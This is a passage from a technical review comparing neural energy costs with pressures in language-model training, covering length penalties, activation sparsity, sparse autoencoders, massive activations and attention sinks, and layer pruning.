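Here η is a step size, and λ stays between zero and a fixed ceiling. The penalty on an answer of length L is λ(L − B)/B if the answer exceeds the budget B, and zero otherwise. When answers are within budget on average, λ falls towards zero, as the shadow price of a cap does when the cap stops binding. With a budget of 2,000 tokens, the average length of a 1.5-billion-parameter model's answers to four sets of maths problems fell from 5,176 to 2,462 tokens, while accuracy fell from 51.1% to 50.3%. With ordinary reinforcement learning, answers averaged 3,484 tokens and accuracy was 48.4%.

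Shorter answers are sometimes more accurate. Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026), in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, compared several length penalties and often found the highest accuracy at an intermediate length. One model solved 24.7% of the AIME 2024 problems with about 6,600 tokens per answer, compared with 19.5% with over 12,000 tokens when it had no penalty. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *DLER*, attribute the loss of accuracy in earlier work to poor optimisation, and report cutting length by more than 70% while exceeding the accuracy of earlier methods. How much accuracy a model loses therefore depends on the training method as well as the size of the penalty.

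### Effects inside the model

A shorter answer can involve more activity than a longer one. If a model solves a problem in 3,000 tokens with 500 active units per token, it uses 1.5 million unit activations. If it solves the problem in 1,000 tokens with 2,000 active units per token, it uses 2 million. A penalty on total activations would therefore favour the longer solution, which a length penalty discourages.

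No known study compares how sparse or selective a model's units are before and after training with a length penalty. Most of the evidence concerns the text models write. In *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* (2026), a length penalty also changed a model's grammar. When the training had no term to keep the model close to the original, the model left out "that" over 98% of the time in two constructions where the word is optional.

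*Activation Steering for Chain-of-Thought Compression* (2025) found a direction in the residual stream that separates concise from verbose reasoning. Shifting the stream along this direction shortened the reasoning without retraining. A length penalty could therefore work mainly by changing how strongly a model uses such a direction, while most units respond as before.

The small weight changes in Arora and Zanette's experiment also make a large reorganisation unlikely. They made about 200 updates to the 7-billion-parameter model, with a learning rate of 0.000002. Their optimizer, Adam, moves a weight by roughly the learning rate at each step, so a typical weight could have moved by at most about 0.0004, or 2% of a weight of 0.02. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (2025) found that reinforcement learning sometimes changes as little as 5% of a model's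 weights. Small changes can still alter behaviour if their effects add up.

A stronger penalty or longer training might make a model do more within each step. *Scaling Competence, Shrinking Reasoning* (2025) found that reasoning grew and then shrank as a model learned a task, and that the trained model still performed well with its reasoning tokens removed. But Li, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Chain Of Thought Compression* that when an answer depends on many facts jointly, the training signal for leaving out the intermediate steps weakens exponentially.

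To test how a length penalty affects activity, researchers could train two copies of a model, one with the penalty and one without, and compare how active their units are on the same text. Comparing them on their own answers would be misleading, because the answers would probably differ in length, and length alone affects some internal measurements. *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo, 2026) found this effect for the path that a model's internal state takes as it generates text.

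### Verdict

None of these pressures is a substitute for an activity cost, although a length penalty comes closest.

| Condition | Training budget | Choice of design | Length penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Depends on activity for each input | No | No | Only on the number of tokens in the answer |
| 2. Operates during learning | It ends learning but adds nothing to the gradient | Only through selection among designs | Yes, through the gradient |
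| 3. Rises with each unit of activity | No. Activity can speed up learning | No | No. It rises with each token, in some versions only above a budget |
| 4. Resists rescaling | No charge on activation size to escape | No charge on activation size to escape | Yes. Smaller activations don't shorten the answer |
| 5. Distinguishes individual neurons | No | No | No |
| 6. Strong enough | It limits what the model learns | It changes the design | It shortens answers, but its effect on units is unknown |

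Limits on training compute restrict how much a model can learn, and developers' design choices determine which weights it has to train. In a dense model, neither makes an active unit use more compute than an inactive one.

A length penalty does penalize computation, and it affects the weights through the gradient. But the penalty per token is the same whether ten units respond or ten thousand, so r in Levy and Baxter's formula is still 1. The penalty therefore favors shorter answers but not fewer active units per token.

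## Sparse activity that appears without any cost on it

None of the pressures examined so far penalizes a unit for responding. Yet in a transformer that uses ReLU, most feed-forward units are silent for any given token, much as most neurons in the cortex are silent at any moment. This sparsity does not by itself show that a hidden pressure is acting like an energy cost.

*The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon* (Li, You and colleagues, 2023) measured how many feed-forward units were active in T5-Base, a language model with 220 million parameters that learns to fill in missing stretches of text. Before training, about half the units were active, because random weights produce positive and negative inputs equally often. After training, only 2.7% were active on average, although nothing in the loss penalized activity. Individual layers ranged from 1.1% to 12%.

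According to Levy and Baxter's formula, a neuron that is active 2.7% of the time is most efficient if activity uses about 130 times as much energy as silence. Someone who knew only the 2.7% figure might wrongly infer a difference that large in T5, where an active unit takes exactly as many operations as a silent one in the dense matrix multiplications.

### Sparse activity on random data

The effect also appears in ViT-B/16, a transformer that classifies images, where 6.3% of units were active. In the first layer of a trained T5, 93.5% of the units responded to fewer than one token in ten, but every unit responded to at least some of the 409,600 tokens tested, so the sparsity does not come from a few busy units and many useless ones.

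Larger models were sparser in percentage terms. In a 32-layer T5, many middle layers had less than 1% of their units active, which no shallower version matched. Wider layers also had a lower percentage of active units, but more active units in total. A brain's energy use depends on the number of spikes, so by that standard the wider models were less energy-efficient.

Li and colleagues then tested whether the data caused the sparsity. They trained vision transformers on images with random labels, on images made of random pixels, and on an endless stream of random images with random labels that never repeated. With fully random labels or random images, fewer than 10% of units were active in every layer. With the endless random data, some middle layers reached 10 to 20%, far below the 50% active before training.

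So sparse activity doesn't require structured data, although the data affect how sparse it becomes. Olshausen and Field's edge detectors, by contrast, depended on the structure of natural images. The experiments don't rule out weight decay as a contributor, because the vision transformers were trained with it, and Li and colleagues did not vary it.

### Why early training silences units

Li and colleagues suspect that the training process itself is responsible. Suppose a unit has activation h, the target is y, and the unit's outgoing weight v is equally likely to be 1 or −1, since training has not yet adjusted it. The squared error is ½(vh − y)². Averaged over the two possible weights, this is

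½(h² + y²)

which is lowest when h = 0, whatever the target. An untrained unit is as likely to push the prediction the wrong way as the right way, so on average it does least harm by staying silent.

Li and colleagues prove a more general version for a ReLU layer followed by an output layer with random weights. For both squared error and the usual next-token loss, the expected slope of the loss with respect to any positive activation is positive, so training initially reduces the activations of active units. With squared error, that slope is the unit's activation times the expected squared norm of its outgoing weights. A penalty on squared activity would also have a slope proportional to the activation, so for a short time the prediction loss acts like a penalty on activity.

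But this pressure fades as the outgoing weights become useful. If v has settled at 1 and the target is 1, the error is ½(h − 1)², so the best activation is 1. The theorem therefore covers only the start of training. In T5, the share of active units kept falling for a while and then levelled off. It may have stayed low because a ReLU unit receives no gradient from inputs that leave it inactive, so those inputs can't directly reactivate it.

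### Large training steps

Training step size may also matter. *SGD with Large Step Sizes Learns Sparse Features* (Andriushchenko, Varre and colleagues, 2022) studies stochastic gradient descent, which computes each update from a small random batch of examples. With large steps, the loss stops falling and hovers at a high level, which keeps the random part of the updates strong.

A ReLU unit's weights receive gradients only from inputs that activate it, so a unit that responds to many inputs receives more gradient noise. Andriushchenko and colleagues conjecture that this noise gradually pushes the network towards units that respond to few inputs. Earlier work proved a similar effect for a very simple linear network, but it remains unproven for realistic networks.

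Their experiments, which trained DenseNets, a type of image classifier, without weight decay, fit this. Near the end of the network, 50 to 60% of features were active after training with small steps, compared with 10 to 20% after training with large ones. These figures aren't comparable with T5's, because the measure counts a group of nearly identical units as one. Large steps could therefore lower the percentage by making units more alike as well as by making them inactive.

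Weight decay raises the effective learning rate. If larger steps make unit activity sparser in language models too, weight decay could have this effect without penalizing activity.

The evidence from transformers is mixed. In *Uncovering Layer-Dependent Activation Sparsity Patterns in ReLU Transformers*, Wild and Anderson (2024) trained a six-layer language model with 32,768 units in each feed-forward layer and measured the share of units that responded at least once in 8,192 tokens. Raising the peak learning rate from 0.001 to 0.003 reduced the share across all layers from 77% to 70%, but raising it to 0.005 had no further effect. In the third layer, the share rose steadily with the learning rate, from 56% to 76%. Some of these differences may be due to chance, since the first layer's share was 13% in the main run and 23% in another run that apparently used the same settings.

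### The same sparsity from different codes

Wild and Anderson's main results also show how little a single sparsity figure reveals about what the units do:

| Layer | Units active per token | Units active at least once in 8,192 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.1% | 13.3% |
| 2 | 6.8% | 79.3% |
| 3 | 7.1% | 71.0% |
| 4 | 6.4% | 73.0% |
| 5 | 2.6% | 86.1% |
| 6 | 3.0% | 95.6% |

The first and last layers are about equally sparse for a single token. But the units in use respond to 31% of tokens on average in the first layer and about 3% in the last. The first layer uses a small group of units for many tokens, while the last spreads its activity across a large group of units that each respond to few. A penalty on total activity would be similar for both layers.

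Wild and Anderson also tested whether the unused units were surplus. They trained a new model in which each layer was only as wide as the number of units it had used before. Each layer again left a similar share unused, although it should have used nearly all its units if the task needed that many. The new model also performed substantially worse. The share of unused units therefore seems to depend more on how training works than on how many units the task requires.

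### ReLU and SwiGLU

Most current language models don't use ReLU. According to *Prox* (2026), a paper on making feed-forward layers faster, the most common choice is SwiGLU, which Llama 3, Qwen3 and Mistral all use. Each unit computes two weighted sums of its input, uᵢ and gᵢ, and outputs

hᵢ = uᵢ · SiLU(gᵢ), where SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e^(−z))

ReLU outputs zero for all negative inputs, but SiLU turns −1 into −0.27, −5 into −0.03 and −10 into −0.0005. SiLU outputs exactly zero only when its input is zero, so almost no units in a SwiGLU model have an activation of exactly zero. Researchers instead set small activations to zero and check how much performance drops.

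In *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* (2025), Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues kept only the largest activations in each layer, enough to make up a chosen fraction of the layer's total. They then looked for the highest sparsity at which a model retained at least 99% of its original performance. Among the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models they tested, larger ones generally tolerated more sparsity. Luo, Song and colleagues' *Sparsing Law* (2025) instead allowed perplexity to rise by 1%, which increases the loss by about 0.01.

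| Model | Share inactive | What counts as inactive | Performance given up |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5-Base, ReLU | 97.3% | Exact zeros | None |
| T5 with 3 billion parameters, ReLU | At least 99.2% | All but the 128 largest activations in a layer, during training as well | About 0.3% in accuracy |
| 2.4-billion-parameter model, ReLU | 93.5% (estimated limit) | Units with weak effects | 1% higher perplexity |
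| LLaDA-8B, SwiGLU | 57% or 68%, depending on which values are removed | Small values | Up to 1% of the original score |

The second row comes from Li and colleagues, who imposed the limit from the start of training. LLaDA-8B has the same architecture as Llama 3 8B but generates text by gradually filling in masked words. It tolerated more sparsity than Llama. Developers can also convert a SwiGLU model to ReLU and train it further, but Szatkowski and colleagues warn that this can reduce quality.

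A model can tolerate sparsity without being sparse. One that still works after losing 60% of its small activations was computing all of them before. An activation's size can also be a poor guide to its importance. Rescaling can shrink a SwiGLU unit's activation a hundredfold without changing the model's predictions, but Szatkowski and colleagues' method would then remove that unit much sooner.

Luo and colleagues found that with more training data, the share of active units fell in ReLU models but rose in SiLU models, although the two kinds performed about equally well. This is the clearest evidence against a general pressure towards low activity. If ordinary training penalized activity the way a limited energy supply does, we would expect both kinds to become less active, or at least not to move in opposite directions.

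They also found that the number of parameters had little effect on sparsity among models with similar proportions, but that models that were deep relative to their width were sparser. This may partly explain why Li and colleagues found larger models to be sparser, since those models also differed in shape. The studies also define inactivity differently, so they don't necessarily conflict.

### Sparse features that come from the tool

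Researchers can make a similar mistake with dictionary-learning tools such as sparse autoencoders. The standard version describes an activation vector x with directions dⱼ and strengths fⱼ, and minimises

‖x − Σⱼ fⱼdⱼ‖² + λ Σⱼ |fⱼ|

The second term penalizes activity, which ordinary pretraining doesn't do. But it applies to the strengths fⱼ in the autoencoder, after the model is trained. Sparse strengths therefore result from the researcher's method and don't show that the model trained under any such pressure.

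Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested how misleading this can be. They applied sparse autoencoders to the residual streams of Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and to copies of the same models with random weights. Instead of the penalty, they set a fixed limit of 32 active features per token. For a stream with 4,096 dimensions, the autoencoder has 262,144 features, so about 0.01% can be active for any token, whatever the model has learned.

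Another language model then wrote a description of each sampled feature and used it to judge which marked tokens activated the feature. In many settings, the scores for these judgments were similar for trained and random models, especially at larger sizes. They fell to near chance in a control that gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared, so the scores depend on some consistent structure in the input.

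That structure could come from the text. Any particular word is rare, so a token's vector may already be a sum of a few directions out of many, x = Dz, where most entries of z are zero. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z, which changes the directions but leaves z just as sparse. Heap and colleagues also found signs in small experiments that random networks can make their inputs look sparser, though they don't know which explanation matters more.

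The features themselves differed, as each feature in the random models tended to respond to one token or a few, while features in the later layers of the trained models responded to a wider range. Heap and colleagues therefore claim only that high average scores can't establish that sparse autoencoders have found what a model has learned, not that the autoencoders miss it. Earlier studies of a one-layer language model and of chess models found clear differences between trained and random networks. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) has since examined whether the method beats random baselines.

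### What would count as evidence

To show that a particular pressure makes a model sparse, researchers have to vary that pressure and hold everything else fixed, including the data, activation function and width. They should then compare the models' own units on the same text over several runs, because Wild and Anderson's results suggest that runs can differ considerably.

Weight decay is hard to test in isolation because it also changes the effective learning rate. Suppose 3% of a model's units are active with decay and 6% without it. The comparison needs a third model, trained without decay but with its learning rate adjusted to match, as in D'Angelo and colleagues' experiment. If 3% of the third model's units are active too, the learning rate explains the difference.

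A pressure can pass this test without resembling a metabolic constraint. Step size, for example, may well make units sparser, but it doesn't penalize activity. So it also matters which units become inactive as the pressure increases. In the earlier example, a penalty on activity removed the always-on unit and spared the tennis unit, while weight decay did the reverse.

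## Massive activations and attention sinks

Most units in a ReLU model are inactive on any given token, but a few values in a transformer's residual stream can be thousands of times larger than the values around them. These large values usually appear on the first token of a text, and nothing in training penalizes such activity. The tokens that carry them also tend to receive a large share of the model's attention, so the values may have a function rather than being excess that an energy penalty would prevent.

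### Outliers in channels, tokens and attention

Outlier features are channels (entries of a vector) whose values are unusually large on many tokens. By 2021, researchers had noticed them in GPT-2 and BERT, two early transformers. In 2022, Tim Dettmers and colleagues found that these features made 8-bit matrix multiplication difficult. They also found that setting just 0.1% of the values to zero raised perplexity by 600 to 1,000%, according to *TWEO* (Liang, Shao and colleagues, 2025).

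*Mitigating the Impact of Outlier Channels for Language Model Quantization* (Nrusimha, Mishra and colleagues, 2024) defines an outlier channel as one whose average magnitude is more than six times the average over all channels. In the paper's billion-parameter model, such channels emerged early in training, mostly where blocks read the residual stream. Their values, unlike those of ordinary channels, centred on a nonzero number, so an outlier channel acts partly like a constant that the model adds to every token.

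Mingjie Sun and colleagues introduced the term "massive activations" in 2024, after following the largest values from layer to layer. They call a single value in a token's vector massive if it exceeds 100 and is also more than 1,000 times the vector's median magnitude. They found such values on only a few tokens, almost exclusively first tokens and delimiters such as full stops.

An attention sink is a token that receives a great deal of attention regardless of its meaning. Xiao and colleagues identified sinks in 2023 while studying how to run language models over long streams of text, where the first few tokens dominated the attention weights. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, reports that in LLaMA and similar models the first token often gets the most attention in 98% of heads. Sinks and massive activations usually occur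 on the same tokens, but a model can have either without the other, because sinks are defined by attention weights and massive activations by the size of values in the residual stream.

### How large the values are

Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models*, ran the same 5,000 texts through 24 open models from eight families and recorded the largest absolute value anywhere in each model. These are some of the results:

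| Model | Type | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B-it | Dense | 696,320 |
| gpt-oss-20b | MoE | At least 43,008 |
| Qwen3-32B | Dense | 35,328 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Dense | 30,848 |
| Ling-mini, after 20 trillion tokens | MoE | 10,240 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Dense | About 1,850 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | MoE | 1,512 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | MoE | 132 |

In 22 of the 24 models, the maximum was in the residual stream. Twenty models met the 2024 criterion for massive activations. Qwen2.5-1.5B did not, because its peak of 7,968 was only about 570 times the median magnitude in that token's vector (13.9).

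Chen and colleagues found that two MoE models had peak activations 14 and 23 times lower than dense models of similar size from the same families. But gpt-oss-20b, also an MoE model, had a higher peak than any dense Qwen model they tested, so expert routing alone doesn't keep peaks small. Within a family, larger models usually had higher peaks. Ling-mini's peak rose with training, from 7,648 after 5 trillion tokens to 10,240 after 20 trillion.

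How extreme a massive activation is depends on whether we measure activity by squared or absolute values. Suppose a token's vector has 4,096 channels of magnitude 1, and one of them rises to 3,818. Its square is then about 3,560 times the sum of the other squares, but a penalty on absolute values would not quite double for this token, because the other channels still add up to 4,095. If only one token in a text of 4,096 tokens has such a value, the text's total squared activity rises by 87% and its total absolute activity by 0.02%.

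A penalty that grows linearly with activation size, which is closer to how the brain uses energy, would therefore do fairly little to discourage massive activations in the residual stream, while a squared penalty would discourage them strongly. Neurons also have a maximum firing rate, which would rule out a response thousands of times stronger than normal even if energy were plentiful.

### How a model produces them

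*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traces massive activations through Llama and Qwen models. Qwen3-8B has 72 blocks if attention and feed-forward blocks are counted separately. Block 14, a feed-forward block, writes extreme values into a few channels of the residual stream. They stay there until blocks 70 and 72 roughly cancel them by adding values of about the same size with the opposite sign. The blocks in between add values to these channels that are typically a hundred to a thousand times smaller.

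The amplification comes from the SwiGLU units. SiLU barely changes a large positive number, so a strongly active unit outputs roughly the product of two weighted sums of its input. When both sums respond to the same direction, doubling the input along that direction quadruples the output. For a channel k that becomes extreme, Sun and colleagues found that a single direction s dominates:

outputₖ ≈ λₖ (s · x)²

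Here x is the normalised input, s has length 1, and λₖ is an unusually large constant. With 4,096 channels, RMSNorm without its gains gives x a length of 64. The squared dot product of s and x is typically about 1 when x points in a random direction, but 4,096 when x points exactly along s. The affected channels share nearly the same s, so they become extreme together and in almost fixed proportions.

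First tokens line up with s because each can attend only to itself, so the early attention blocks apply the same linear map to it in every text. In seven models, more than 98% of the vocabulary produced massive activations when placed first, but rarely did so in later positions. Full stops and line breaks can behave similarly because many early-layer heads at these tokens attend mostly to the token itself.

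RMSNorm then makes vectors with the same extreme value nearly identical. In the example with 4,096 channels, it divides every entry by about 59.7, so the value of 3,818 becomes 64.0 and each value of 1 becomes 0.017. Two tokens with the same extreme value but unrelated values elsewhere then have a cosine similarity of 0.9997, where 1 means the same direction. Sun and colleagues describe massive activations as implicit parameters because they supply later blocks with nearly the same vector in every text.

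An attention head computes a nearly constant key from this vector. If the head's queries generally point towards that key, the token gets a high score whatever the text is about. If it scores 10 and each of a thousand other tokens scores 1, it gets 89% of the attention.

### Disagreement about the origin

In *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) also trace massive activations to one layer, layer 7 in Qwen3-4B. But they attribute the effect to the feed-forward block together with the RMSNorm before it, because the largest gains in that RMSNorm fall on channels where the first token is already strong. The disagreement is partly about where to count these gains. Sun and colleagues leave them out of their formulas because they can be multiplied into the weights that follow, so their feed-forward block includes what Shi and colleagues attribute to the normalisation.

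A single layer may not produce the massive activations in every model. Chen and colleagues saw a sudden jump followed by a plateau in Qwen2.5 and gpt-oss, but a more gradual rise with depth in Qwen3.5 and Gemma, the family with the highest peaks. Sun and colleagues trained a model with attention blocks in place of all the feed-forward blocks, and its activations still built up over several layers to a peak of 637. SwiGLU blocks seem to be an efficient way to produce extreme values, but not the only way.

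Trained weights are enough to produce massive activations, even without real text as input. Liang and colleagues fed random numbers into a trained Qwen2.5 model with half a billion parameters, and it still produced values above 1,000, whereas a model with random weights stayed below 10 on real text. They argue that the cause has nothing to do with the data, but the model learned its weights from text, so the text may have helped shape them. An older explanation, that outlier channels come from the uneven frequency of tokens, could still be right about training.

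### Changing one ingredient at a time

Sun and colleagues trained Llama-style models with 7 billion parameters, varying one part of the recipe at a time, to find out what drives the two phenomena. They report training on 100 billion tokens, although the settings they list (5,000 steps of 2 million tokens) come to 10 billion. For each model they measured perplexity, the largest activation and the sink ratio, which comes from Gu and colleagues' 2024 study of when sinks emerge. The sink ratio is the share of attention heads in which one token in the first half of a 64-token text receives, on average, more than 30% of the attention.

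| Change from the baseline | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (weight decay 0.1, RMSNorm before each block) | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| No weight decay | 10.4 | 33.8% | 12,275 |
| Twice as much text | 9.5 | 63.3% | 1,848 |
| Attention blocks in place of feed-forward blocks | 10.8 | 73.9% | 637 |
| Sandwich normalisation | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Sandwich normalisation, with only queries and keys normalised on input | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
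| DynamicTanh in place of RMSNorm | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| A gate for each channel of a head, set by the current token's vector | 10.0 | 4.5% | 202 |
| One such gate for each head | 10.1 | 6.4% | 186 |
| A fixed gate for each channel | 10.1 | 42.2% | 1,922 |
| Loss counted only at positions 1,024 to 5,120 | 10.1 | 8.0% | 42,365 |

None of these models had a penalty on large activations, yet the largest activation ranged from 92 in one model to 42,365 in another. The lack of a penalty therefore can't explain the difference between them. At most, it allows other causes to produce extreme values.

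Weight decay kept the peak activation to 3,818, less than a third of the 12,275 reached without it. This is consistent with decay limiting the size of the weights. An extreme activation is roughly a product of three weights, two on the way into a SwiGLU unit and one on the way out, so weights 48% larger along this path would be enough to produce the higher peak. But decay also changes the effective learning rate, which the experiment did not control for. The higher peak brought no benefit, since the model without decay had fewer sinks and slightly worse predictions.

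The normalisation experiments show that attention sinks can persist when massive activations shrink. Sandwich normalisation adds a second RMSNorm to each block's output, which limits how much the block can add to the residual stream at once. The peak activation fell by 86%, while the sink ratio barely changed. DynamicTanh squashes each entry separately instead of dividing by the length of the whole vector, so one huge entry no longer shrinks the others and can't turn the vector into a constant. The peak fell even further, but the sink ratio rose to 61.0%. These models still used the first token as a sink, so they must have marked it in some other way.

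Sandwich normalisation doesn't guarantee small activations, however. Google's Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 models also normalise both the input and the output of each block, yet Gemma-3-27B-it has the highest peak activation in Chen and colleagues' survey. This may be because RMSNorm's learned gains can become large on a few channels.

The last row of the table shows the opposite case, an enormous peak with few sinks. Sun and colleagues conclude that sinks mainly help heads concentrate on nearby tokens, which matters most when the context is short. But they always measured the sink ratio on 64-token texts, and this model's training loss had ignored all positions before 1,024. The low ratio could partly reflect testing the model at positions it wasn't trained to predict.

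They also suggest that the sink ratio indicates how well training is going, but the evidence is mixed. Doubling the amount of text raised the ratio and improved perplexity. Keeping the learning rate constant after its initial rise also raised the ratio, to 56.8%, but perplexity worsened to 10.7.

### Keeping a head quiet

A head's attention weights have to sum to one, even when no earlier token is relevant. Without a sink, the head would average the values of irrelevant tokens and add the result to the residual stream. If it instead puts 90% of its attention on a sink token whose value vector is close to zero, it adds only about a tenth as much. On this view, the attention on the sink is not wasted, because it mostly switches the head off when no other token is relevant.

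Other accounts also centre on softmax. According to Shi and colleagues' summary, Gu and colleagues treat sinks as biases in the keys that carry no information and arise because softmax requires the attention weights to sum to one. The remedies that Sun and colleagues list include Gu and colleagues' replacement of softmax with a sigmoid, which removes this requirement. Barbero and colleagues proposed in 2025 that sinks also keep the vectors of different tokens from blending too much as they pass through many layers.

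Gated attention tests the off-switch idea more directly. In the version that Qiu and colleagues studied in 2025, the model multiplies a head's output by a learned gate:

gated output = σ(W_g x) ⊙ head output

The function σ keeps each gate between 0 and 1, x is the current token's normalised vector, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. The gate lets a head contribute nothing, wherever its attention goes. When Sun and colleagues added such a gate for each channel, the sink ratio fell from 46.0% to 4.5% and the peak from 3,818 to 202, while perplexity changed by only 0.1. A fixed gate, which has the same value for every token, left most of the sinks in place. So heads seem to require a way to turn off their output for some tokens but not others, and a sink provides one when the architecture does not.

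The same idea may explain the low peaks in Qwen3.5, whose full-attention layers have output gates. But these models also replace most of their softmax attention with linear attention, which keeps a fixed-size running summary instead of comparing each token with all earlier ones. Su, Sun and colleagues (2026) studied smaller hybrid models in *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models*. Where one layer in 12 used full attention, the sink token's largest values almost always came immediately before a full-attention layer. When the researchers trained models with the full-attention layer at a different depth, the peak moved with it.

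This is good evidence that massive activations serve softmax attention. A feed-forward block can write an extreme value at any depth, but in these models the extreme values appeared just before softmax attention layers. Adding output gates to the full-attention layers made the values much smaller, though a small peak remained.

Trained models also depend on massive activations. When Su and colleagues deleted only the four largest entries at the input of each full-attention layer, average accuracy fell by 22 to 64% relative to normal operation. This shows that a model trained to use massive activations can't suddenly do without them, but not that models need them in principle, since the gated models predicted just as well with almost none.

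Sinks may still be stronger than they need to be. Shi and colleagues masked some channels of the attention input where the RMSNorm gains were large, which weakened the sinks without removing them. In a fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, this raised accuracy on science questions from 86.7% to 87.5% and on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 53.8% to 54.3%. The improvements are small, but a strong sink may limit how well attention can adapt to the text.

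Usefulness helps explain why massive activations occur, while the lack of a penalty on activity helps explain why they grow so large. If the lack of a penalty were enough to produce them, the gated models should have had them too. But usefulness doesn't account for their size. With the other 4,095 channels at 1, an extreme value of 500 becomes 63.5 after normalisation, and the maximum is 64. Raising the value to 3,818 gives 63.99, and 12,275 gives 63.999. In this example, growth beyond a few hundred barely changes the normalised value, and a penalty on activity would presumably reduce it.

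A penalty on activations might not remove the sinks. The baseline model's sink ratio of 46.0% means that about 470 of its 1,024 heads had a sink. If most of these sinks rely on the first token, an extreme value on that token helps to reduce the output of hundreds of heads at every later position. A penalty on what heads write to the residual stream would favour this arrangement, but a penalty on the largest value in the stream would discourage it. The model saves no computation in either case.

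### Penalising the values directly

Liang and colleagues added a penalty on the size of activations to the training loss:

L_total = L + λ · mean((|x| / τ)⁴)

The mean covers every value in the residual stream after every layer. λ is generally 0.01 and τ is generally 3. With τ at 3, a value of 1 adds 0.012 to the sum used to compute the mean, a value of 3 adds 1, and a value of 30 adds 10,000, all before multiplication by λ.

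They trained GPT-2 models of several sizes on web text. In the largest model with a 16-bit baseline (1.6 billion parameters), the peak fell from 32,889 to 19 and perplexity improved from 13.84 to 12.39. In the smallest (124 million), the peak fell from 823 to 17 and perplexity from 20.04 to 18.68. The baselines may have been weak, since training collapsed at the two sizes in between, where the comparison uses the best checkpoint before the collapse. Part of the improvement could therefore come from more stable training. Even so, the results show that models of this size don't need massive activations to predict well.

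A lower peak could mean only that the model shrank the entire residual stream, which normalisation would then have undone. Rounding to 8 bits with one shared scale tests for this, because the damage depends on how large the peak is relative to the other values. This rounding raised the 1.6-billion-parameter baseline's perplexity from 13.84 to 1,873, while the perplexity of the model with the penalty rose only from 12.39 to 13.09. The extreme values had therefore become much smaller relative to the rest. Liang and colleagues don't report sink ratios, so the models with the penalty may have kept their sinks, as the models with DynamicTanh did.

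Nrusimha and colleagues had earlier used kurtosis to penalise outliers in each layer's outputs, while rounding the layer's inputs to 4 bits during training. With the rounding alone, their billion-parameter model learned to clip the large inputs but moved the outliers into its weights, much as a model can get around an activity penalty by enlarging later weights. Rounding those weights to 3 bits then gave a perplexity of 32.6, compared with 26.8 for a model also trained with the kurtosis penalty and 23.6 for a standard model without any rounding. The kurtosis penalty alone hardly affected perplexity at full precision, but it didn't make the model tolerate 4-bit activations.

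A penalty that does not depend on the size of massive activations can also remove them. In *Mitigating Attention Sinks and Massive Activations in Audio-Visual Speech Recognition with LLMs*, Anand, Cappellazzo and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama model to transcribe speech and found that some later tokens had become sinks. Their vectors pointed in nearly the same direction as the first token's. Turning one of these vectors towards an ordinary token's, without changing its length, removed both the sink and the massive activations. Turning an ordinary token's vector towards the first token's created both.

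Anand and colleagues therefore penalised the squared cosine similarity between the first token and all others. The later sinks and their massive activations disappeared. The penalty did not target the first token's own sink. In lip-reading from heavily compressed video, the word error rate fell from 45.2% to 34.1%, but it changed little when the input was less compressed.

None of these penalties resembles the energy neurons use. Kurtosis and cosine similarity stay the same if every activation doubles. Liang and colleagues' penalty does rise with activity, but it uses the fourth power, so one channel at 8 adds as much as 4,096 channels at 1. It favours many moderate values over a few large ones even more strongly than a squared penalty does.

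## How much unused capacity large models contain

A neuron uses energy for upkeep even if it never fires, so natural selection should tend to remove neurons that do nothing useful. Training doesn't push a language model to remove idle layers in the same way, because they add to the hardware bill but not to the loss. If engineers can delete large parts of a trained model without harm, the capacity in those parts was not scarce, and arguments that depend on scarcity don't apply to them. Researchers have tested this by deleting layers and experts and by counting units that never respond. How much unused capacity they find depends heavily on how they measure the harm.

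### Removing layers

Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, removed blocks of consecutive layers from seven models with 2.7 to 70 billion parameters. They chose the block whose input and output vectors pointed in the most similar directions, then briefly retrained the model on at most 328 million tokens of web text, a step researchers call "healing".

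Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, hardly changed until 45 to 55% of the layers had been removed from Llama 2 models, 35% from Mistral 7B, 25% from Phi-2 and 20% from Qwen models. It then dropped to 25%, the score for guessing. But next-token loss rose steadily as layers were removed, even when the models were briefly finetuned afterwards to repair the damage. In Llama-2-70B, accuracy on the maths problems in GSM8K also fell as soon as any layers were removed. The removed layers therefore contributed something that MMLU didn't measure.

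Newer models show the same split. In *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models*, Sun, Song and colleagues (2025) removed single layers from Qwen3 and other models without retraining, and found that most of the deeper layers made little difference to the MMLU score. In *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2025) tested Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers, on both MMLU and long reasoning. Its MMLU score again declined gradually, but its AIME 2024 maths score was near zero once 10% of the layers were gone. With two or three layers missing, the model no longer benefited much from more reasoning tokens, and fine-tuning on 10,000 examples restored only part of what it had lost. Another model with one layer missing got stuck repeating that 17 divides 83,521 − 17.

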